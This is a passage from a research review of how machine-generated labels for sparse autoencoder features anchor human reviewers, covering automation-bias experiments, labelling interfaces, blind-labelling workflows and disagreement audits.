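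A reviewer who only needs to describe what activates a feature can therefore expect to correct roughly one label in five, though the sample of 50 is consistent with rates from 10% to 31%. If the label must also cover the feature's effects on the output, one in three is a better guess. Stronger labelling models might lower the one-in-five rate, since Puri and colleagues found that larger models wrote better labels. But stronger models can do little about the one-in-three rate while the pipeline shows them only texts that activate the feature.

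Noisy features need a separate decision. Many reviewers would consider a confident label wrong for a feature with no pattern, but they can say so only if "no clear pattern" is an available answer. Even then, they might be as reluctant to reject a label outright as the annotators in Gutiérrez and colleagues' video study, who never deleted a suggested event.

The definition of a wrong label also determines how much anchoring could matter. By Parkhamchuk and Payne's full criteria, 62% of the labels are right, so reviewers who approve half of the wrong ones would inflate the share judged right by 19 points, as in the earlier example. If only false labels count as wrong, the same reviewers would inflate that share by 2 points. Reviewers who approve the label "belt" may be correct by the standard they have in mind. An approval rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state which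 kinds of error they asked reviewers to reject.

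## What people were shown when they interpreted or checked feature labels

How many wrong labels a reviewer approves also depends on what is on the screen. Someone who sees the label "competition in business" above 20 examples of business news has a different task from someone who sees the same examples and an empty box. No published experiment appears to have compared the two by randomly choosing who sees an automatic feature label, or to have planted false labels among real ones. The human studies of feature labels therefore don't measure anchoring, but readers can often tell from their designs whether anchoring could have affected the results, and in which direction.

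### The closest experiments

The nearest experiments tested visual rather than verbal explanations of an image classifier's decisions. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), 1,150 crowdworkers tried to learn to predict a classifier's decisions. During training, one group saw an explanation with each image, another saw none, and a third saw a map of the parts of the image that stand out to the eye, which gave no information about the classifier. These maps made people worse at predicting the classifier's decisions, and the researchers concluded that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

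An irrelevant suggestion can therefore make it harder for people to learn from the evidence. But the experiment can't show how often reviewers would adopt a false label, because participants couldn't have adopted the map as an answer.

In *HIVE* (2021), participants saw visual explanations of a classifier's predictions and judged whether the predictions were correct. For bird photographs with one common type of explanation, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. At those rates, the share of predictions that people accepted would be almost useless as a measure of the classifier's accuracy.

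The researchers call this confirmation bias, but they had no group without explanations, so the study can't show that the explanations caused the leniency. People in such a group would have had nothing to base their judgments on, because the researchers had removed the class names to keep people from relying on what they already knew.

### Labels in Neuronpedia and circuit-tracer

Outside experiments, researchers often see labels while they are trying to explain one of a model's answers. Many of them use an attribution graph, the kind of diagram that GPT-5 mini annotated for Patel and colleagues. *circuit-tracer*, a program released by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues in 2025, can draw one for any prompt. It calculates how strongly each active feature and each prompt token directly affects the other features and the likely next tokens. The features come from transcoders, which are similar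 to sparse autoencoders but approximate what part of a network computes instead of reconstructing its activity.

A graph can start with thousands of features. The program removes those with little influence, but usually too many remain to read one by one, so researchers sort them into named groups called supernodes. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how Gemma 2 responds to another prompt, which asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In their account, features related to Texas become active first, followed by features that promote the word "Austin", and there is also a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. The quality of such an explanation depends on how well the features in each step are described.

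Users had made over 7,000 of these graphs on Neuronpedia when Lindsey and colleagues wrote. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025), by the site's founder, explains that many of the graphs show a short machine-written label by default when a user hovers over a feature. It says that labels let people understand a feature quickly "without having to read its top activations". This helps someone with hundreds of features to get through, but it also means that users often form an impression of a feature before they have seen any evidence. To read the examples, they can open the feature's own page after seeing the label.

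In the same post, an older method had labelled one feature "citation numbers". The new method labelled it "say 8", because in every example the token after the point of highest activity was an 8. A researcher studying how the model adds 3 and 5 would see that a feature labelled "say 8" belongs in the supernode that produces the answer, but might leave it out without opening the examples if it were labelled "citation numbers", because it would look irrelevant. Readers of the finished diagram would then have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

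Labels can also mislead because many describe only what activates a feature, while a graph shows what features do. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, compared the two for 215 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2. The concept that activated a feature was the same as the one it promoted in only 29% of cases, different but related in 64%, and not clearly connected in 7%. For example, Neuronpedia labelled one feature "Isolation and individualism". The feature responds to the word "alone" but promotes words such as "horrible" and "cruel", which someone reading only the label would not expect. The percentages are approximate because a language model helped sort the features, and two researchers who sorted a sample by hand agreed only 70% of the time.

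In circuit-tracer's browser interface, a user can relabel a feature by selecting it, clicking "Edit" and typing a new description. Holding down the G key while clicking on several features groups them into a supernode, which the user can rename by clicking on its label. The instructions for these steps don't include reading the examples.

Keeping a default label is even easier, because it takes no action. A default label on a graph may therefore influence people more than the parsers influenced Berzak and colleagues' reviewers, who had to mark every word. When a researcher names a supernode, readers may also take the name for a human judgment, even if it rests on machine labels that nobody checked.

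### Rating a label beside its evidence

The simplest way to have people check labels is to show each label with some of the feature's examples and ask how well it fits. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) had people rate labels for neurons in an image-recognition network, one label at a time. The researchers considered having them rank several labels for the same neuron, but an earlier method's labels came from a different collection of images and would have looked wrong beside the new images, whatever their quality.

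The researchers also gave no example ratings, because they thought detailed guidance might influence people's judgments. But the label itself can influence them too. Someone who sees the label "animal" beside pictures of wings may rate it highly without thinking of "wing", which a competing label might have brought to mind. This would raise the ratings, and would also distort the comparison between methods if people were more lenient towards natural-sounding labels.

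Liu and colleagues took more precautions. They built an AI agent that writes three descriptions of each feature, covering what activates it, what it promotes and how the two are connected. A language model then scores the third description from 1 to 5. Two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders rated 40 features on a similar scale to test whether people agreed with these scores. They did not see the scores, the model's reasons or each other's ratings, but they did see the agent's descriptions, which they were rating.

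The two researchers' ratings agreed closely with the model's scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81 for one and 0.78 for the other. If a score of at least 4 counts as a pass, the first researcher agreed with the model on 38 of the 40 features and the second on 37.

The scores were hidden, so raters could not have copied the model's, but the descriptions could still have influenced them. One description links a feature's response to currency terms with its tendency to promote the names of countries. Someone who has just read this will probably look for that link in the evidence and may find it more convincing as a result. The scoring model read the same description. If a fluent description raises both the model's scores and the raters' scores, the two will agree even where the description is wrong, so anchoring would make the model's scores look more trustworthy than they are.

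The two researchers also judged, without seeing the model's answer, whether the concepts at the two ends of each feature were the same, related or unconnected. They agreed much less on this (kappa 0.58) than on which descriptions passed (kappa 0.83). This fits the concern above, because people may agree less when they have to supply an answer than when they grade one that is already there. But it may simply be harder to decide whether two concepts are the same or only related.

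The choice of features probably raised the correlations too, because correlations tend to be higher in a more varied sample. Liu and colleagues deliberately included features with low, middle and high scores, whereas most of the 250 features in their main experiment had scored well by the end. When a second language model rescored features from the main experiment, its rank correlation with the first model was 0.65. The difference in samples may be why two models appeared to agree less than a model and a person did.

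### Checking a machine's categories

Some reviewers check the category a machine has assigned to a feature, rather than a description of it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied which kinds of features best predict brain activity in people listening to stories. GPT-4 read the 20 tokens that activated each feature most strongly, with a few words of context, then wrote a short description and assigned the feature to one of five categories. Semantic features respond to meaning, syntactic features to grammatical role, and lexical features to the form of a word. Prediction features track how uncertain the network is about the next word, and all remaining features are classed as "other".

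The study's main finding is that semantic features alone achieve 94% of the best predictive performance. Because this finding depends on GPT-4's categories, two graduate students in computational linguistics checked 500 features from one layer of GPT-2 XL, 100 from each category.

| GPT-4's category | Share that the students put in the same category |
|---|---|
| Syntactic | 86% |
| Lexical | 84% |
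| Semantic | 82% |
| Prediction | 79% |
| Other | 62% |

Guo and colleagues do not make clear whether the students saw GPT-4's category before choosing their own. They write that the students "relabeled" some features, which suggests that the students started from GPT-4's answer. They also write that the students "independently categorized" the features, but this could mean independently of GPT-4 or only of each other.

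The figures don't settle the question. Guo and colleagues give the overall disagreement as 14%, but the agreement rates in their table average 79%, which implies 21% disagreement. The 14% may be how often the two students disagreed with each other. According to the full table, the students also put exactly 100 features in each category, as GPT-4 did, which would be very unlikely if they had judged freely. They may have known how the researchers chose the sample, or the researchers may have rescaled the table.

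If the students did see GPT-4's categories, anchoring would have raised their agreement with it. If they adopted its category in a third of the cases where they would otherwise have chosen another, as Berzak and colleagues' reviewers did with the parsers, their agreement without seeing its answers would have been only about 68%.

Guo and colleagues tested how many wrong categories their results could withstand by randomly reassigning up to 20% of the categories. Semantic features remained the most important kind, and the match between their results and earlier maps of the brain weakened but stayed statistically significant. They concluded that the findings would hold even if GPT-4 made many more mistakes than the 14% disagreement suggests. A disagreement of 21% is slightly outside the range they tested, and 32% is far outside it. Not every disagreement is GPT-4's mistake, but its real mistakes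 are likely to follow a pattern, which could distort the results more than random changes.

The researchers also had Claude 3 Opus categorise 200 of the features with the same prompt. It agreed with GPT-4 about semantic features more closely than the students did (kappa of 0.87 versus 0.78). This shows that another model can reproduce the categories, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may share blind spots.

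### Independent verdicts, then an audit

In one study, people and a model independently judged the same features. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked for features that control personality traits, such as extraversion, in a language model's writing. They found 723 candidates and had that language model answer questions with each feature turned up or down to different degrees. The human and model judges then decided whether the answers made sense and whether the trait clearly changed with the feature.

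A Qwen3 language model judged all the candidates. Three psychologists also judged them separately, then discussed the cases where they differed until they agreed. The table shows how many candidates the model and the psychologists each accepted.

| | Psychologists accepted | Psychologists rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepted | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Model rejected | 35 | 402 | 437 |
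| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the model found 103 (75%) of the psychologists' 138 features. But the psychologists rejected 64% of the features the model accepted, even though the model was instructed to reject a feature when unsure. The kappa between the model and the psychologists comes to only 0.31, while a similar measure of agreement among the psychologists averaged 0.74 before any discussion.

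The model's verdicts could not have anchored the psychologists, so these figures fairly measure how much the two disagreed. The results may not carry over to feature labels, because the judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on the effects of features and did not assess descriptions. But they show that a model's judgments can differ greatly from those of experts who haven't seen them.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model was a useful aid but needed human oversight. In their final procedure, one psychologist checks the model's answers and passes uncertain cases to a panel of three. This saves a lot of work, but unlike the psychologists in the comparison, this psychologist starts from the model's answer.

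Anchoring would make the auditor accept too many features. Suppose the panel's verdicts in the comparison were all correct, and an auditor reviewed the 286 features that the model accepted. Without the model's influence, the auditor would keep the 103 valid ones. An auditor who went along with half of the model's mistakes would keep about 195, only 53% of which would be valid. An audit limited to these 286 features would also miss the 35 valid ones that the model rejected.

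The panel may not catch these mistakes, because it sees only the cases the auditor is unsure about, and anchoring can remove that uncertainty. An auditor who already believes that a set of answers becomes more extraverted may see the change clearly when reading them and have no reason to ask for a second opinion.

The comparison could serve as half of an experiment on this question, because the panel's verdicts already show what psychologists conclude without the model's help. If other psychologists audited the model's verdicts on the same 723 candidates, the difference between their conclusions and the panel's would give an estimate of how often people adopt the model's mistakes.

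### Writing a description before seeing one

People can also describe a feature themselves, so that researchers can compare their description with the machine's. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of MILAN, a 2022 method for labelling neurons in vision networks, validated its labels this way.

Chiaburu and colleagues used a similar approach to test an automatic score for features in vision networks. A model first writes captions for 16 parts of each image. Google's Gemma then reads the captions for five images that strongly activate a feature, along with how active the feature is in each part, and writes a label. Gemma uses that label to predict where the feature will be active in ten other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, as in the method of Bills and colleagues.

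Sixteen people described two features and made predictions about them, as Gemma had. Most of their descriptions mentioned branches for one feature and water for the other, as Gemma's did. But their predictions were less accurate, scoring an average of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with Gemma's 0.66 and 0.88.

Seeing Gemma's labels would have anchored the participants, making their descriptions more similar to Gemma's and the labels look more reliable. If they hadn't seen the labels, anchoring can't explain why the descriptions matched, and the match is better evidence for the labels than the same people's approval would have been.

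But branches and water are easy to see and name. People and machines may differ more on less obvious features, as they did when Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts wrote longer labels with more qualifications than the pipeline did. Independent descriptions can also share a mistake if they come from the same strong examples, as they did for the buffer feature.

People who write first may still anchor on what they have written. The feature was inactive in six of the 20 images used for the prediction task. Seven of the 16 participants recognised all or nearly all of these cases, and those seven had also written more detailed descriptions. Someone who had written only "nature" would probably expect some activity in almost any outdoor photograph. More careful people may simply have done better at both tasks. But if vague descriptions did mislead participants, anchoring lowered the human scores in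 this study and made Gemma's look better by comparison.

### Deciding only whether a concept is present

A researcher can test a label without asking raters to judge it. The researcher turns the label into a question about a single input, such as "Is there water in this picture?", and doesn't tell raters whether the feature is active on that input. Comparing their answers with the feature's actual activity shows how well the label fits. The three people who took over the scoring model's job in *C²R* did something similar, but they had to predict whether the feature was active.

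The label can still influence people, because someone looking for water may see it in a shiny road. But this doesn't necessarily raise the label's score. Suppose the feature is active on five of ten pictures, and raters see water in four of those five and in one of the others. Their answers match the feature's activity on eight pictures. If the question makes them see water more readily, they might see it in all five active pictures but also in three of the inactive ones, so the score would fall from eight matches to seven.

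This protection disappears if all the pictures come from the feature's strongest examples. Raters who see water in eight of ten such pictures would score the label at 80%, and more generous raters who see it in all ten would score it at 100%. Generous rating can lower a label's score only if the test also includes inputs on which the feature is inactive and raters can't tell which ones they are.

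## Blind labelling and other ways of delaying or hiding the suggestion

A suggested label can't influence a reviewer who hasn't seen it, but hiding it completely also gives up whatever the machine got right. Most experiments have therefore tested showing people the suggestion only after they answer, wait or ask for it. These measures often make people less likely to accept wrong advice, but can also make them less likely to accept correct advice.

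### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays of 40 dogs and decide whether each of 33 possible findings was present. An AI tool gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the tool's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the output and could revise their answers. The right answers came from 10 to 13 experts who had labelled the images earlier.

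| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that radiologists also identified | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Images for which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The two rows that separate right from wrong advice cover only the findings on which experts usually agree. Answering first made radiologists less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The AI was right about 94% of all findings, so radiologists had little to gain from resisting it, and overall accuracy was about the same in the two groups. Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately also agreed with one another slightly more (kappa 0.55 versus 0.49).

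The clearest sign of anchoring came from findings near the 60% threshold. Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once identified 20% of the findings that scored just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. For radiologists who answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%. The difference in the AI's confidence is too small to explain a jump from 20% to 48%, so the flag itself must have influenced the radiologists. It mostly affected their answers on findings that needed no urgent care. For critical findings, the order made little difference.

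Radiologists who gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and switched to the AI's answer in about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with it. Radiologists who saw the output immediately adopted roughly a fifth of the AI answers they would otherwise have rejected, according to the adoption-rate formula. The comparison is rough because it uses rounded figures and different people, but it supports the earlier concern that the switch fraction underestimates a suggestion's influence on people who see it immediately.

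Radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image whether or not they answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, though individual times varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. Those who answered first still felt that the AI slowed them down, rating its effect on their speed at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 in the other group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people dislike reopening a diagnosis they have just finished.

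A trial with doctors also found no accuracy benefit from answering first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the analysis first averaged 85%, and the three-point difference between the groups could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the AI first did significantly better, by about nine points. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so following it was usually a good idea, and the trial provides little evidence about how people respond to its mistakes.

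Answering first took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds compared with 631), or a minute and a half longer without the six doctors who didn't always follow the instructions. At least 95% of the doctors in each group enjoyed using the system, so answering first doesn't always make a tool unpopular.

In the same trial, the doctors' answers also anchored the AI. Doctors who answered before consulting the AI then pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them despite its instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had received them, and 3% when it hadn't. A feature-labelling pipeline should therefore write its label without access to the reviewer's description.

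*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (2025) reports a more favourable result for answering first. Physicians were most accurate when they saw the AI's advice after making their own diagnosis, and they were better at telling right advice from wrong. They also examined the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. The physicians thought aloud during the experiment, which may have made the advice harder to dismiss than it was for Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists.

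Recording an answer first doesn't prevent anchoring, however. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, both independently and with an AI's estimate. The study measured how far they moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) / (AI's estimate − own estimate)

The average was 0.51, so an expert who had estimated 30% and then saw an AI estimate of 50% would typically settle on about 40%. Experts moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not this improved their answer, and moved further under time pressure. People can adjust a numerical estimate partway, but a radiologist either changes a diagnosis or keeps it, which may help explain why so few of the radiologists' diagnoses changed. Reviewers can also partly adjust a feature description, for example by adding a phrase from the machine's label.

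### Making people ask, wait or think longer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three ways of delaying a suggestion. They asked online workers to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, workers had to click to see its suggestion. In another, they answered before seeing it and could then change their answer, and in the third they waited 30 seconds for it. In other conditions, workers saw the suggestion at once or had no AI. Each worker completed two randomly chosen conditions, and the analysis included 199 people.

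The table shows how often workers picked the right ingredient to replace. The figures for cases where the AI was right are estimates based on the other two rows.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Suggestion delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When suggestions appeared immediately, wrong ones led people to miss about 84% of the answers they would otherwise have got right, and right ones corrected a little over half of those they would have got wrong. With a delay, both figures were about 45%. Delaying the suggestion reduced the harm from wrong advice much more than the benefit from right advice. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. If it had been right only 60% of the time, the same rates would have made the delayed designs about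 five percentage points more accurate.

The three delays didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that recording an answer works better than waiting 30 seconds. Workers found the delayed designs more complex, but didn't like them significantly less than immediate suggestions. When the AI was wrong, the delays improved accuracy most among people who said they enjoyed demanding thinking, but those people also liked and trusted the delayed designs less.

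Giving people more time seems less reliable. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022, first circulated in 2020), the study by Rastogi and colleagues that Collins criticised, online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. In the first experiment, 47 workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and couldn't move on early. They rejected 48% of the errors planted in the advice with 10 seconds and 67% with 25. They disagreed with about 10% of the other predictions whatever the time limit, so more time seemed to help them reject wrong advice without making them more sceptical overall. But each worker saw only two planted errors at each time limit, and the trend was only just statistically significant.

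The second experiment, with 479 workers, gave some of them 25 seconds for cases where the AI was unsure and 10 seconds for the rest. This did little to help when the AI was unsure and wrong. In those cases, these workers were right 37.5% of the time, compared with 36.4% for people who had about 18 seconds for every case and 61.8% for people who worked without the AI and had 25 seconds. Another group had the same variable time limits but was also told whether the AI's confidence was low or high, and was right 43.8% of the time. No group received the confidence information without the variable limits, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time contributed to the improvement.

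One drawback of the variable limits was that workers who weren't shown the AI's confidence accepted 84% of its confident predictions, compared with 88% in the groups whose time didn't depend on confidence. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these workers underestimated the AI's accuracy because they spent longer on the doubtful cases. Average accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, including people who worked without the AI.

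Designs meant to make people think can also make automation bias worse, according to research cited in *Who Does What?* (2026). Another option is to never show the machine's answer and instead ask people smaller questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 items where a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 points when the model was right but had no clear effect when it was wrong. Asking smaller questions didn't produce this gap. A feature reviewer could similarly answer "Is the active word always a verb?" without seeing a label, as long as the question doesn't just restate the machine's label.

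### Two annotation projects that chose differently

*WhoSaidIt*, from the language-learning company Duolingo, shows model output to annotators only after they have made their own judgments. The stated reason is to avoid anchoring. From about 195,000 texts that people had already labelled, the project selected a smaller set in 11 languages, with extra cases where a model disagreed with the old labels. One trained annotator per language relabelled this set, and a senior expert checked random cases and some remaining disagreements with the model.

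The original annotators had worked without the model, so the team could count the cases they had missed. This would have been much harder if the annotators had started from the model's labels. Their independent judgments also helped the team find the model's mistakes, such as treating "mom" as a sign that the speaker was a parent even when the text was about somebody else.

The project can't show how much anchoring it avoided, because no comparable group saw the model's labels first. It also couldn't measure how often annotators agreed, because each language had only one. The relabelling wasn't completely independent of AI, because GPT-4o had helped identify the patterns that experts turned into the new guidelines. A model can therefore influence how annotators understand a category even if they never see its labels. The same could happen if feature reviewers had to choose from categories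 that a model had proposed.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer*, by contrast, went back to showing its two annotators the model's answers for another 160 texts, because hiding the answers in the small comparison described earlier had slowed them down and barely lowered agreement. The annotators were judging 24 emotional qualities of Polish texts, without formal definitions of those qualities.

Even if hiding the model's labels lowers agreement only slightly, seeing them may sway people in a sizeable share of the cases where they would have disagreed. If people agreed with the model 78% of the time when its labels were visible and 73% when they were hidden, they adopted nearly a fifth (5 of every 27) of the labels they would otherwise have changed. The comparison was too small to reliably distinguish an effect of this size from no effect.

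The published agreement scores don't settle the matter either. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the two annotators' agreement was 0.79 with each other, and 0.82 and 0.80 with the model. This pattern would appear if both annotators had adopted some of the model's answers. But it could also appear because the model's answers were majority votes over three runs, which may have made them more consistent than either person's.

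The team used the agreement scores as evidence that the model's labels matched human judgment, so blind labelling would have been worth the extra time, at least on a sample. Showing the labels would be easy to defend if the team had only wanted corrected labels.

### Testing a feature without a label

Researchers who only want to know whether a feature is interpretable can do without labels. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, show a rater five short texts. Four activate the feature to a similar degree, and one activates other features but not this one. The active words are highlighted in the four, and random words are highlighted in the other. The rater has to find the odd one out, and would be right 20% of the time by guessing. The task doesn't require anyone to describe the pattern, so there is no suggested label to anchor the rater.

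Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% with the strongest examples. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same test had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. This is higher than the correlations Paulo and colleagues had found between human ratings and label-based scores, perhaps because this time the people and the model did the same task.

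The raters had designed the test, so other people might score lower. They also saw only about 10 to 20 sets of texts per feature, so any single feature's human score could easily be off by 20 points. The random highlights may also reveal some answers. If the highlighted words in one text are "the" and "of", that text may look odd whatever the other four have in common.

A more basic limit is that the test doesn't identify what a feature responds to. The feature for "under someone's belt" would get the same score whether its label was right or just "belt". The test can help researchers compare sparse autoencoders, but it can't provide the labels people need to search features or read an attribution graph.

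Other measures that avoid labels may not be interchangeable with this one. Paulo and Belrose tried a method that takes less compute, in which a small model measures how similar the activating texts are, but its scores correlated at only 0.48 with the human scores. For vision features, Chiaburu and colleagues found that standard interpretability measures didn't correlate with one another or with their label-based score.

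### Describing one feature before seeing its label

A reviewer who needs a label can write one before seeing the machine's. The order matters because a wrong label can still fit the examples a reviewer checks. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, whose label on Neuronpedia was about third-person singular verbs. "Hates" is such a verb, so a reviewer who had read the label first could check 20 examples without finding anything wrong. But when the researchers generated new texts from the label, the feature wasn't active on them.

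In a blind review of this feature, the pipeline writes and stores its label before the review, and the reviewer's screen hides it. The reviewer gets the feature by number, because finding it through a search for "verbs" would reveal the label. The screen shows strong and weak activating examples and some texts on which the feature is inactive, which might include a film title with "Loves" and an ordinary sentence with "hates".

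The reviewer then writes a description, such as "the word 'Hates' in film titles", and notes how confident they are. The system saves this entry so that nobody can change it later. The form also offers "no clear pattern" as an answer, which is important to offer before the label appears. In an experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgment 35% of the time without AI advice but only 1% of the time with it. Paying people for accuracy raised the rate with advice to just 7%. Reviewers who have read a confident label may be similarly reluctant to call a feature noisy.

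Next, the machine's label appears beside the saved description. If the two differ, the reviewer has to think of a text that would distinguish them and run the network on it. For example, "She walks to work" contains a third-person singular verb but no film title, so if the feature is inactive on it, the machine's label is too broad. This step is meant to stop reviewers from dismissing the machine's label as quickly as Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists dismissed the AI's findings, but none of the experiments described here tested it.

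Finally, the reviewer keeps, edits or replaces their description and gives a reason. Suppose the reviewer wrote only "the word 'Hates'" and the machine's label mentioned film titles. The reviewer could test the word in an ordinary sentence, find that the feature was inactive, and add the titles. The log would keep the first description, the machine's label and the final version. Anyone who wants the best available label can use the final version. To estimate how often the machine's labels are right, researchers should compare them with the first descriptions.

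### The cost for thousands of features

If a blind description takes five minutes, one person would need about 340 hours to describe the 4,096 features that Bricken and colleagues focused on. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that later sparse autoencoders had 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, too many for anyone to evaluate in full. At the same rate, a million features would take about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work. Reviewing them with visible labels would still take nearly 28 years if blind work takes 50% longer, as it did in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*.

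People can therefore review only a small share of the features in a large sparse autoencoder, and they have to choose which ones to describe blind. Researchers could estimate how often a pipeline is wrong, to within about five percentage points, by describing 400 randomly chosen features. That would be enough however many features the autoencoder has, and would take roughly 33 hours, but it wouldn't correct the labels outside the sample. When a published argument depends on particular features, researchers can describe those blind as well. For an attribution graph with 50 important features, this would take about four hours.

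A version of Berzak and colleagues' hybrid scheme could have two models label each feature and also send people the features whose labels conflict. But if both models described the "Hates" feature as third-person singular verbs, it would never reach a reviewer. People should therefore also review, blind, some randomly chosen features on which the models agree.

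## Adjudication, disagreement audits and tests of the label itself

When a blind description differs from the machine's label, a further judge decides which one to keep, or the people who disagree discuss the case until they settle it. This process, called adjudication, can correct individual labels, but it can also bring back the influence that blind labelling removed.

### What adjudicators see

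An adjudicator who knows which label is the machine's may favour it or hold it to a stricter standard. The judges in the annotation studies didn't know which labels came from the machine. Berzak and colleagues' judges usually preferred the human-based labels, while those in *THIVLVC* and *Agreement Is Not Quality*, who judged newer systems, had no clear preference. None of these studies repeated the comparison with the sources visible, so we can't tell how much knowing them would have changed the verdicts.

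The source of a label is also hard to hide when labels are free text. Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts wrote long labels with qualifications, while the pipeline produced short ones, and an adjudicator would probably learn to tell them apart after a few dozen features. Rewriting every label in the same style would help, but it could remove a qualification that makes a label correct.

If adjudicators see only the cases where someone objected, even perfect adjudication will miss the wrong labels that every reviewer accepted. Suppose 200 of 1,000 machine labels are wrong, and two reviewers who can see the labels each accept half of the wrong ones. If they make their mistakes independently, both will accept about 50 of the same wrong labels. If both find the same wrong labels plausible, the number could be as high as 100.

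Double reading of mammograms has the same weakness. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, the radiologists discussed only mammograms that one of them had flagged, so whenever the AI's results led one to change an assessment from suspicious to normal, that mammogram might no longer be discussed.

Mikulová and colleagues' design was safer because the two unaided annotators could still disagree when the other two had both accepted a parser error. An adjudicator of feature labels could also check some random cases, as the senior expert in *WhoSaidIt* did. Ideally, these would be mixed in with the disputed cases, and the adjudicator would not see the reviewers' votes.

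### Comparing blind and aided reviewers

A disagreement audit estimates how much the suggestions changed the results overall, while adjudication settles single cases. Suppose reviewers have seen the machine's labels for 10,000 features and approved 81% of them. The researchers draw 300 of these features at random. Two people who haven't seen the labels each describe all 300, using the same examples and form as the aided reviewers.

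A judge then decides whether each person's description means the same as the machine's label. Approving a label is easier than independently writing one that matches it. Someone might write "having experience under one's belt" and still consider "idioms with the word belt" acceptable. The aided reviewers should therefore also submit a final description, edited or not, so that the judge can apply the same standard to everyone. For simplicity, the example assumes that the judge counts a label as a match exactly when the aided reviewer approved it.

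The table shows invented results for the 300 features. Each column compares one person's matches with those of the first blind person, who matched the machine on 198 features.

| | Second blind person | Aided reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the machine where the first blind person didn't | 30 | 60 |
| Didn't match the machine where the first blind person did | 30 | 15 |
| Total matches with the machine | 198 (66%) | 243 (81%) |

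Only 30 of the aided reviewer's 60 extra matches with the machine are more than we would expect from ordinary disagreement, because the second blind person, who hadn't seen the machine's label, also matched it on 30 features where the first didn't. The aided reviewer differed from the machine on 15 features where the first blind person matched it, compared with 30 for the second blind person, so the suggestion also appears to have removed 15 disagreements. Together, these changes account for 45 features, or 15 percentage points.

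This reasoning assumes that the reviewers are otherwise alike. A strict reviewer and a lenient one could differ by 15 points even if neither saw a suggestion, so researchers should assign the roles at random and rotate them, as Berzak and colleagues did.

Auditors should also compare the two blind descriptions with each other. Suppose they match on 216 features, and on 168 of these they also match the machine's label. The other 48, where the two people agree with each other but not with the machine, are the best candidates for machine errors. If the aided reviewer accepted the machine's label on 24 of the 48, those 24 would be the clearest cases to check for anchoring. On another 24 features, all three descriptions differ, perhaps because the feature has no clear pattern.

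### Deciding whether two descriptions match

The judge needs a practical rule that doesn't depend on wording, such as asking whether two people, each using one of the descriptions, would pick out the same texts. Someone using "buffers and barriers" and someone using "something that separates, shields, or protects" would both pick a text about a buffer zone and leave out one about *Buffy*. Someone using "words beginning with buff" would pick both texts.

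The judge can apply both descriptions to ten real texts and require the same answer on at least nine. Some of the texts should nearly fit, because almost any two descriptions of a feature about buffers will give the same answer on an unrelated text such as a bread recipe. The judge shouldn't know who wrote each description, or whether a pair comes from two people or from a person and the machine.

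People can disagree about the comparisons, as the two researchers in *From Input to Output* did, so a second judge should repeat some of them. A language model could make the comparisons more cheaply, but it might favour descriptions written in a model's style.

### Correcting the approval rate

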